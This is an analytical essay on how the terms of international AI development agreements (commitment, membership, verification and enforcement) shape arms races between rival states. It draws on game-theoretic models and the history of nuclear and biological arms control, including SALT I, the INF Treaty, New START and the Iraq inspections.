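# How the design of international agreements on AI development affects arms races between rival powers

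## Arms races, agreements and the terms that can be written into them

In an arms race, rivals build up military or strategic capability in response to each other. Political scientists call agreements to limit such a race arms control. They usually follow Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This includes limits on the number of weapons, as well as rules about where a state may station its forces or how it may use them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counted about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms imposed by victors, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as bargains between equals.

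An agreement on AI development might limit compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on) or the training runs that use compute to produce new AI models. It might also restrict research or rule out some military uses. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI, but as of early December that year no rival powers had announced such limits. The evidence therefore comes from models of arms races, technical proposals and the record of older agreements about armies, ships and nuclear weapons.

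### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Game theorists describe an arms race as a prisoners' dilemma. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and neither controls the other's choice. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigned a payoff to each possible outcome for a pause in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In the table, the rows are one state's choice and the columns are its rival's. Each entry is the first state's payoff, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

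| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (restraint while the other races) |
| **State races** | 3.2 (cheating unanswered) | 1.0 (mutual racing) |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing. The state therefore races in either case. The rival reasons in the same way, so they end up with 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by holding back. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken.

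Gan calculates these payoffs by giving each state a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control, which two evenly matched states would share. Catastrophe wipes out both values, and its probability is 10 percent if both states pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gains all the strategic control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

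Gan presents the inputs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the sizes of the payoffs deserve little weight. The order of the payoffs makes the situation a prisoners' dilemma, and that order depends on beliefs about risk. If one state advancing alone were as dangerous as both advancing, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the same formula would put the payoff from unanswered cheating at 2.2, below the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Each state would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected its rival to do so, and the main difficulty would be trusting the rival rather than resisting the temptation to cheat. Governments' fear of the technology may therefore matter as much as the terms of any agreement.

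Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, found that states are more likely to cooperate when exploitation gains a state little and does its victim little harm, when mutual restraint is worth a lot, and when mutual racing is very bad. A state is also readier to cooperate if it thinks the other side will. In terms of the table, an agreement helps if it lowers the 3.2 or raises the 0.6. Inspections could do both, since a state that learns of a breach early can respond before it has lost much. The "security dilemma" in the title is that one state's precautions tend to make another less secure. Jervis found the dilemma milder where defence has the advantage over attack and where defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

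### Why a promise is not enough

Even if two states both prefer 2.5 to 1.0, a promise to hold back isn't enough, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Each government knows that the other would still do better by breaking its promise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this a commitment problem, in which two sides can't reach a bargain they would both prefer because at least one would have an incentive to renege.

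Within a country, a firm can sign a contract with a competitor it distrusts because courts and police will enforce it. States have no equivalent, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, by which Fearon means the absence of any authority able to police agreements. The United Nations Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but its permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them, so it cannot be relied on to enforce agreements among the largest powers. Governments could in principle create a stronger body, but they guard their sovereignty closely and rarely give coercive power to anyone else.

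States that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain an agreement without a judge to enforce it. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) starts from the Folk theorem, which shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation if they meet again and again and care enough about the future. With Gan's payoffs, if the two states play many rounds and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheat gains 0.7 at once (3.2 instead of 2.5) but loses 1.5 in every later round. A state therefore does better by cooperating as long as it values the next round at least 32 percent as highly as the present one (0.7 divided by 2.2), which is not a demanding condition. An agreement that meets this condition is self-enforcing, because each party keeps it to avoid ending up worse off.

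But the calculation assumes that the victim of cheating survives to the next round. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise, and repeat encounters don't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead. Trade disputes are rarely like this. The case for an AI agreement depends partly on whether an AI race would be. Gan's game has no second round in which to punish a state whose secret advance went unanswered.

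Fearon also showed how the problem can remove every peaceful bargain between two states. Let state A win a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if its opponent B does. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of fighting, as shares of whatever is in dispute. A will leave a peaceful division alone only if its share is at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will do so only if A's share is at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Some division satisfies both only when

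*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>,

or in words, when the advantage of striking first is no greater than the combined cost of war. Take a cost of 10 percent for each side. If A wins 60 percent of the time by striking first and 50 percent otherwise, any split that gives A between 50 and 60 percent will hold. If the odds are 70 and 40 percent, A insists on at least 60 and B will concede at most 50, so no split holds, even though both would be better off without the war. Fearon doubted that states often reach this extreme. European leaders in July 1914 had exaggerated ideas about the value of attacking first, and even they did not reason quite this way. Large first-strike advantages more plausibly shrink the room for a settlement and make other quarrels harder to resolve.

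Shifts in power create a related difficulty. A rising state may sincerely offer to respect its neighbour's interests, but it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon traced such preventive wars to the rising state's inability to bind its future self, rather than to growth as such. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) went further, arguing that a common mechanism links preventive war with pre-emptive attack. Both arguments concern war in general, and applying them to AI requires assuming that a lead in AI would shift power between states on a similar scale.

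### What negotiators can write down

A design feature is a term of an agreement that the parties could have written differently. Between rivals, the most important terms concern commitment, membership, verification and enforcement. These overlap with a scheme Koremenos and colleagues drew up to compare international institutions, from trade bodies to arms treaties.

| Design feature | What the parties settle | Nearest dimension in the 2001 framework |
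|---|---|---|
| Commitment mechanisms | How long the agreement lasts, how a party may leave, how the parties revise it | Flexibility |
| Membership | Which states belong | Membership |
| Verification | How each party checks that the others are keeping the rules | Centralization, if a common body collects the information |
| Enforcement | What happens to a party that breaks the rules, and who makes it happen | Centralization, if a common body judges or punishes |

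The framework's two further dimensions are scope (the range of issues an agreement covers) and control (how its members make decisions).

A shallow form of flexibility is the escape clause, which lets a state set aside an obligation in special circumstances, such as a sudden surge of steel imports, while the rest of the agreement stands. A deeper form is the sunset clause, which ends the whole agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Commodity agreements, for example, typically run for five to seven years before they need renegotiation. States bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer, so a longer term does not always mean a firmer commitment, and a demand for permanence can prevent an agreement altogether.

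Verification and enforcement fit the framework less neatly, because rivals often do both for themselves. States watch one another with satellites and intercepted signals (known as national technical means), and members usually punish violations themselves even where a central body exists. At the World Trade Organization, a panel decides whether a country has broken the rules, and the injured country then retaliates within set limits. Vaynman treats the means of observing compliance as a design element alongside the five dimensions and gives it special importance in arms control. A state can often develop a weapon in secret, and a rival that wrongly trusted it may lose more than it would have spent on arming.

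The prisoners' dilemma has only one outcome for mutual restraint, but governments negotiating a real agreement must choose among many possible limits, some better for one side and some for the other. Koremenos and colleagues call this the distribution problem. For example, an AI pause could freeze the leader's advantage, or it could begin only after the follower had caught up. Both would count as mutual restraint, but the two governments would rank them in opposite order.

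Koremenos and colleagues expected the nature of the problem to shape an agreement's terms. When the temptation to cheat is strong, they expected states to keep membership small, partly because if one of three members cheats, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. When states disagree over who gains more, extra members can help by making more trades possible. An AI agreement could easily face both problems, and no membership rule solves both, so negotiators would also need other measures, such as linking AI to other issues. Their expectations are conjectures about which terms states choose. It is harder to establish whether the terms change behaviour, because governments may agree only to what they already meant to do.

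### Three meanings of stability

Calling an agreement stable may mean that it survives, that the parties comply with it, or that the rivals do not return to racing, crises or war. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows that an agreement can be stable in one of these senses but not in others. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Before the pandemic, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

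Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia used the single five-year extension that the treaty allowed. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended both inspections and the exchange of data on stockpiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Vladimir Putin would resume them only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if arms control talks included France and Britain. He also said that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits. The treaty remained in force until it expired on 5 February 2026.

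New START lasted as long as its terms allowed, but compliance was mixed. Russia stopped meeting its obligations on inspections and data, though both governments said they still observed the numerical caps, as Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026). But Donald Trump called the treaty "grossly violated", and the dispute was harder to settle without inspectors. The rivalry clearly worsened. Washington and Moscow cut their high-level military link in 2021 and restored it only as the treaty lapsed, and for much of that time they backed opposite sides in a European war. Relations might have been worse without the treaty, so this doesn't prove it was useless. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* pointed out that its expiry left the two countries with no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

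Scholars and policy analysts disagree about what would make an agreement on AI more likely to succeed. Some think verification is decisive, because states will accept limits only if each can detect a breach in time to respond. Others put enforcement first, because detection deters cheating only if states expect to end up worse off when caught. Still others favour regular consultation among a few great powers, as in the Concert of Europe after 1815, so that governments can settle disputes their treaties did not foresee. Sceptics reply that states make and keep agreements when doing so already serves their interests, and that the design of the agreement adds little.

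## The case that verification decides

If each government could detect the other's cheating in time to respond, neither would need to trust the other or guess its intentions. The strongest version of the case for verification is that rivals could then agree to any limit, and that when they fail to agree, it is usually because they can't check each other's compliance.

The United States has similarly considered a treaty verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. This standard allows small violations to go undetected, because a few hidden missiles matter less to a country that has hundreds of its own.

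Inspection close enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side in a conflict. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and use it to explain why states keep paying for arms that they could negotiate away. If observation were the only obstacle, governments could remove it by letting inspectors in, since weapons are easier to show to an outsider than a government's resolve is, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced.

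### One state may arm and the other watches

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states are dividing something both want, and state B may arm while state A watches. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to inspection, whether to accept A's offer, and then whether to invest secretly in arms. If the investment fails, B can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, but B is already stronger and A has to offer it more.

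Without a deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out, and A either tolerates this or fights. A expects B to arm even without inspections, but keeping inspectors out protects other information that A could use in a conflict.

A deal would save both sides the costs of arming and fighting. B agrees not to arm, and in return A offers better terms, which it withdraws if it catches B cheating. In a closed deal, A relies on its own monitoring, including spies and national technical means such as satellites. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States and Russia would run these technical systems even if they had no treaties to verify. *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says many states can't afford them and would prefer international checks. In an open deal, B also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over data.

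Either kind of deal has to meet the transparency requirement, which is that A's monitoring must be good enough to deter B from arming in secret. Let *λ* be the chance that B's investment succeeds in a given round, *k* its cost, and *τ* the chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded. Let *δ* be the value of the next round relative to the present one. *G* is what B gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by avoiding arming and conflict. A closed deal is possible if and only if

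*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right-hand side is B's expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose by cheating, where *S* is the largest reward A can offer for good behaviour. B forfeits this reward if its investment succeeds, because A then knows about it, or if the investment fails but A detects it. Better monitoring raises *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive.

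Suppose, for illustration, that *δ* is 0.9 and the dispute is worth 10 over all future rounds. Without a deal, the two states fight, leaving A with 5.5 and B with 4 and destroying the other 0.5. B would get 7 if it armed successfully, so *G* is 3 and *S* is 0.5. If an investment costs 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, cheating has an expected profit of 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.17. To deter B, A needs at least a 31 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt.

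If satellites and spies fall short of that, B would have to admit inspectors, and the deal would also have to meet the security requirement. Inspection must not help A so much that A would rather attack than keep the agreement. Let *W* be A's payoff from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection. Let *N* be B's payoff once it has armed, and *P* its payoff if it expels the inspectors and then fails to arm. The requirement is

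1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*P*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

The right-hand side is the total that the two states can share. The left-hand side adds up the present round, what A could get by exploiting its inspections, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal. In the example, *N* is 7 and *P* is 4, so *W* can be at most 5.81, only 0.31 more than A would get from a conflict without inspections.

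Suppose that unilateral monitoring gives A a 10 percent chance of detection, and that each additional 10 percentage points shifts 0.1 of the conflict payoff from B to A. An open deal is then possible with a detection chance between 37 and 41 percent. The minimum rises from 31 to 37 percent because A is better placed to fight and demands more from the deal, which leaves less to reward B. If each 10 points shifts 0.2 instead, A needs at least a 48 percent chance of detection, but B can safely allow only 26 percent. No level of inspection satisfies both states, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman reached similar results when both states could arm and inspect each other. A severe trade-off for either state was enough to prevent agreement.

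If inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal would therefore be possible even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A would be slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn immediately that B was arming and so would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

However, their proof assumes that each round is short, so that B has little chance of succeeding before A can react. If the chance of success in the example were 50 percent instead of 10, cheating would have an expected gain of 1.25, while B could expect to lose at most 0.45 even if A detected every attempt. A state therefore needs time to respond as well as the ability to detect cheating. If an AI project could produce a decisive lead in one step, inspectors might see it happen too late for their state to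 respond.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse for weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places and more closely. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon) mostly requires visits to a few large plants. Verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons could require searches of many military bases, where tests of explosives for nuclear weapons can look like ordinary explosives tests. Inspection is also riskier for a closed society, which has more to hide, and at sites that hold other secrets.

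The secrets that inspections would expose may be weaknesses. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. By contrast, governments could limit large warships between the wars without inspectors, since spies could see them under construction. AI partly resembles both cases, because data centres are large but the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes. An AI agreement would depend heavily on whether technical methods could check how a state uses its chips without exposing everything else it does with them.

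### Counting launchers from space

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory partly by comparing two attempts to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also worried that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal how American warheads worked and how they would get past Soviet defences. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a June 1964 meeting on the verification plan shows that officials had not settled how to control launchers or whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance.

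The United States and the Soviet Union did reach agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty on missile defence and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons in Moscow on 26 May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Neither agreement relied on inspectors. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reprinted, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment.

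Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the agreement possible. The United States dropped its demand for inspections because it could now check compliance from space. The negotiators also switched to limiting launchers, such as missile silos and submarines, because satellites could reliably observe these but not the missiles themselves. This detail supports the theory better than the agreement's success does, because it ties a particular term to what each side could see.

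The timing fits less well. Coe and Vaynman's appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, which puts fifteen years between the two negotiations instead of eight. American intelligence had also improved considerably before the 1964 proposal. In September 1961, new information led the United States to sharply cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A CIA account (1975) credits clandestine, communications and photographic intelligence with closing the information gap by the end of 1961. Still, counting missiles once is easier than monitoring a freeze. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* reported the first positive identification of Soviet missile complexes but warned that significant gaps remained.

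Politics also contributed to the delay. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and that a freeze would have kept it behind. According to the State Department, Soviet leaders later put off talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of an announcement that formal talks would begin. Better satellites probably made an agreement without inspectors possible, but they don't explain why it took until 1972.

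Relying on satellites also left large gaps in the Interim Agreement. Verifying the number of warheads would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused, as the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* pointed out. The agreement did not limit warheads, and it explicitly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. Both could therefore comply with it and still compete by adding warheads and improving their missiles.

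### Inspecting a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites alone could not verify it, because the missiles' mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". This matched the Reagan administration's general move from "adequate" to "effective" verification, a stricter standard that relied more on inspections. The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons.

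American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. Critics nicknamed the American proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant.

A Soviet missile factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The ban was particularly difficult to verify there because the two missiles had identical first stages and looked alike from the outside. If American inspectors opened every canister leaving the factory, they would learn far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed monitoring only one production facility. American experts designed an X-ray sensor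 for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside a closed canister and identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one.

This is the best evidence in Coe and Vaynman's study that the design of an inspection can make an agreement possible. In their model's terms, the sensor raised the chance of detection without giving the United States much advantage in a conflict. The two governments also accepted that some violations might go undetected. Soviet suspicion continued, and officials later complained that the scanner collected images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

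Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risks. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned that inspectors would see the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military but do little to change the balance of power. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive verification, and at one point Soviet negotiators offered more access than the Americans wanted.

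It is therefore hard to separate the sensor's effect from Gorbachev's, especially as Vaynman argued in 2026 that leadership changes can open the way to arms control. Coe and Vaynman measure how severe the trade-off was by what policymakers believed about it. If leaders who want a deal tend to play down the risks of inspection, those beliefs may be a result of wanting the agreement as much as a cause of it. The sensor is firmer evidence because it changed what inspectors could physically learn.

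### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Iraq is the clearest example of two requirements that could not both be met. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, planning to resume once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The United States invaded in 2003.

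Unilateral monitoring could not have reassured Washington. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned about much of this only after a family quarrel led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect. Iraq also still had the scientists it needed to restart its programmes quickly. Coe and Vaynman argue that only permanent and very intrusive inspections would have been enough.

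But such inspections could have helped the United States to overthrow Saddam. It was already supporting his domestic opponents, and the 1998 Iraq Liberation Act made regime change official American policy, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman point out that the office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Inspectors needed to interview its staff and search the palaces where he lived, which would have revealed how his security worked. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was still hiding weapons.

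Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would have been avoided. The evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections is much better than the evidence that war would have been avoided. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American hegemony. If the second school is right, even conclusive proof of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion.

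Iraq may also have doubted that openness would be rewarded. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued that further disclosures about Iraq's weapons made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam's government struggled to control its own subordinates as well. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that complies receives better terms. If Iraq's leaders did not expect better terms, more transparency alone would not have given them a reason to cooperate.

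A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. This is difficult because the arming state has to believe that its rival can't infiltrate the inspectors, as the UN mission in Iraq shows. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with the problem by restricting access. Inspectors could closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted perfect inspection may have been demanding something Iran could not safely accept.

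### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Biological laboratories can be small, and their military work can resemble medical research. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that satellites and spies could not reliably monitor such a ban, and that states would therefore be unable to agree to one without inspections. States signed the convention anyway, and the Soviet Union broke it by running an enormous secret weapons programme.

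Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an outcome in which neither arming nor conflict occurs. A treaty that one party is secretly violating doesn't meet that definition, so the convention doesn't refute their theory. Even so, it shows that states will sign a treaty and keep it in force when they can't verify it. Weak monitoring explains the failure of compliance better than it explains whether the agreement exists.

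An agreement that nobody can check may also make its members less safe. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that a state which wrongly believes a threat has gone is less likely to develop other defences against it. A rival may also be more willing to cheat if cheating can't be detected. Both warnings fit the convention, although it's impossible to tell from its history whether inspectors would have found the Soviet programme or deterred Moscow from starting it.

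The United States nevertheless opposed stronger monitoring in 1991. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme Coe and Vaynman cite, write that Washington passed up the chance to inspect Russian facilities primarily to protect its own biodefence work. The choice is strong evidence that the trade-off matters, because American officials had learned what a country could hide without inspections and still considered inspections at home too risky.

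### Violations that everyone can see

Coe and Vaynman say that the races they studied, including the one between the great powers before the Second World War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They calculated this from inflation-adjusted data on national military spending. The figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the spending better verification could have prevented. They claim that a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each race.

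They also chose the cases themselves, looking for different periods, weapons and kinds of state. This tests the theory more widely than the Cold War alone would, but it does not show how often the trade-off blocks agreements, because governments that never considered a limit leave no negotiating record to study. The archives did provide evidence against one rival explanation. Jervis's work might suggest that states would limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone, but interwar negotiators could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

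The model also leaves out the distribution problem. A makes one offer in each round and B accepts or rejects it, so they never deadlock over how to divide the gains. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind, which gave it a reason to refuse even a perfectly verifiable freeze.

Verification also depends on what happens after someone detects a possible breach. The Congressional Research Service describes judging compliance as essentially political. Leaders have to decide whether ambiguous activity breaks the rules and whether it matters. They may then raise it with the other side, change their own forces or abandon the treaty.

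Soviet silo construction shows how verification can go wrong. The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed "special-purpose silos", or launch control facilities, among the alleged Soviet infractions. Satellite images may show a new silo but not its purpose. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces false alarms. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

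The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections in any American-Soviet agreement, but the two countries still abandoned it later, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

Even a clear violation may go unpunished, because punishment also harms the state that carries it out. In the model, A responds to cheating by ending the deal, and both sides return to arming or conflict. But if A catches B before B has succeeded, both would still be better off if A forgave the attempt and the deal continued. If B expects A to reason this way, it can cheat openly.

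## The case that enforcement decides

Those who put enforcement first argue that detection doesn't deter cheating unless the consequences outweigh the gains. A state negotiating with a rival should therefore ask what anyone would do about a breach, and how soon.

### How late a punishment can come

When two states play Gan's prisoners' dilemma repeatedly, the threat of a permanent return to racing deters all but very impatient states, provided that it takes effect in the next round. Suppose instead that one state starts racing in secret and the other responds only *k* rounds later, perhaps because detection is slow, the evidence is disputed or a paused programme takes time to restart. The cheating state gets 3.2 in each of those *k* rounds and 1.0 in every round after that.

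Let *δ* again be the value of the next round relative to the present one. Averaged over the whole game, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>) + 1.0*δ*<sup>*k*</sup>, while restraint is worth 2.5. Restraint is therefore at least as good when

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

The top of the fraction is what the cheat gains in each round before the punishment starts, and the bottom is how much the punishment then lowers the cheat's payoff.

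| Rounds before punishment starts (*k*) | Lowest *δ* at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive because the gains come first and the losses later. Most governments could still be patient enough to comply. If a round is a month, a *δ* of 0.83 means valuing a benefit a year away at only a tenth of the same benefit today. If a round is a year, a government could tolerate even a six-year delay if it discounted next year's benefits by less than 17 percent. A leader who expects to lose office soon may be less patient than that, but delay alone wouldn't ruin most agreements.

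The greater danger is that the cheat wins before the punishment starts. If the punishment still works with probability *s* when it comes, and the cheat otherwise keeps getting 3.2 forever, the condition becomes *sδ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.32. Even a perfectly patient state would then cheat if *s* were below 32 percent. A state with a *δ* of 0.9 and a six-round delay would cheat unless *s* were at least 60 percent. Gan reaches the same 32 percent in a single-round game where a cheat caught in time gets 1.0 and one who escapes gets 3.2. A 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time removes the incentive to cheat, but it offers little protection if a state cheats anyway, since the attempt would succeed 68 percent of the time.

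These calculations also assume that the injured state will carry out its threat. Gan shows that returning to the race is worthwhile only if the strategic control a state recovers, weighted by its chance of survival, exceeds the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe combined. With the original payoffs, the weighted gain in control is 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so returning is worthwhile.

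But those payoffs set the value of survival at 1 and of control at 4. If both states also value survival at 4, the injured state gets 2.8 by racing in reply and 3.0 by waiting, so it does better to let the cheat go ahead. A state that expects this gets 5.6 by cheating, compared with 5.2 from mutual restraint.

In Gan's formula, the threat of a new race stops being believable once survival is worth more than 3, but cheating remains tempting until survival is worth 8. Governments between those values fear AI too much to race in reply to cheating, but would still cheat for a chance of winning. Convincing leaders that AI is dangerous could therefore weaken an agreement that relies on that threat, unless it frightened them so much that they no longer wanted to cheat.

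### Deep agreements and shallow ones

The treaty record seems to contradict this emphasis on punishment. States keep most of their treaties, even though few treaties penalise violations. Scholars of the "managerial" school, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changes that governments can't control. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness rather than sanctions, which they thought were costly and could set off a cycle of retaliation.

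Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this meant enforcement was unimportant. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after the board cuts their rehearsals by three-quarters. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may be playing easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they may avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

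Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value the next period at 95 percent of the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country answers a breach with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. A country that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the offence, though the punishment can take a different form.

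American arms agreements since 1945 fit this argument fairly well. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze intercontinental missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty are harder to explain, since they required large cuts without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody could tell how far the treaties had altered Soviet behaviour. This is reasonable, but their examples of shallow agreements also depend on a guess about what each side would have built without them.

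Trade offers better evidence because governments deepened the rules and strengthened the penalties at the same time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the World Trade Organization, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they removed that veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. They may have wanted both the deeper cuts and the stronger penalties for other reasons. The new system also still depended on its strongest members, and the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges.

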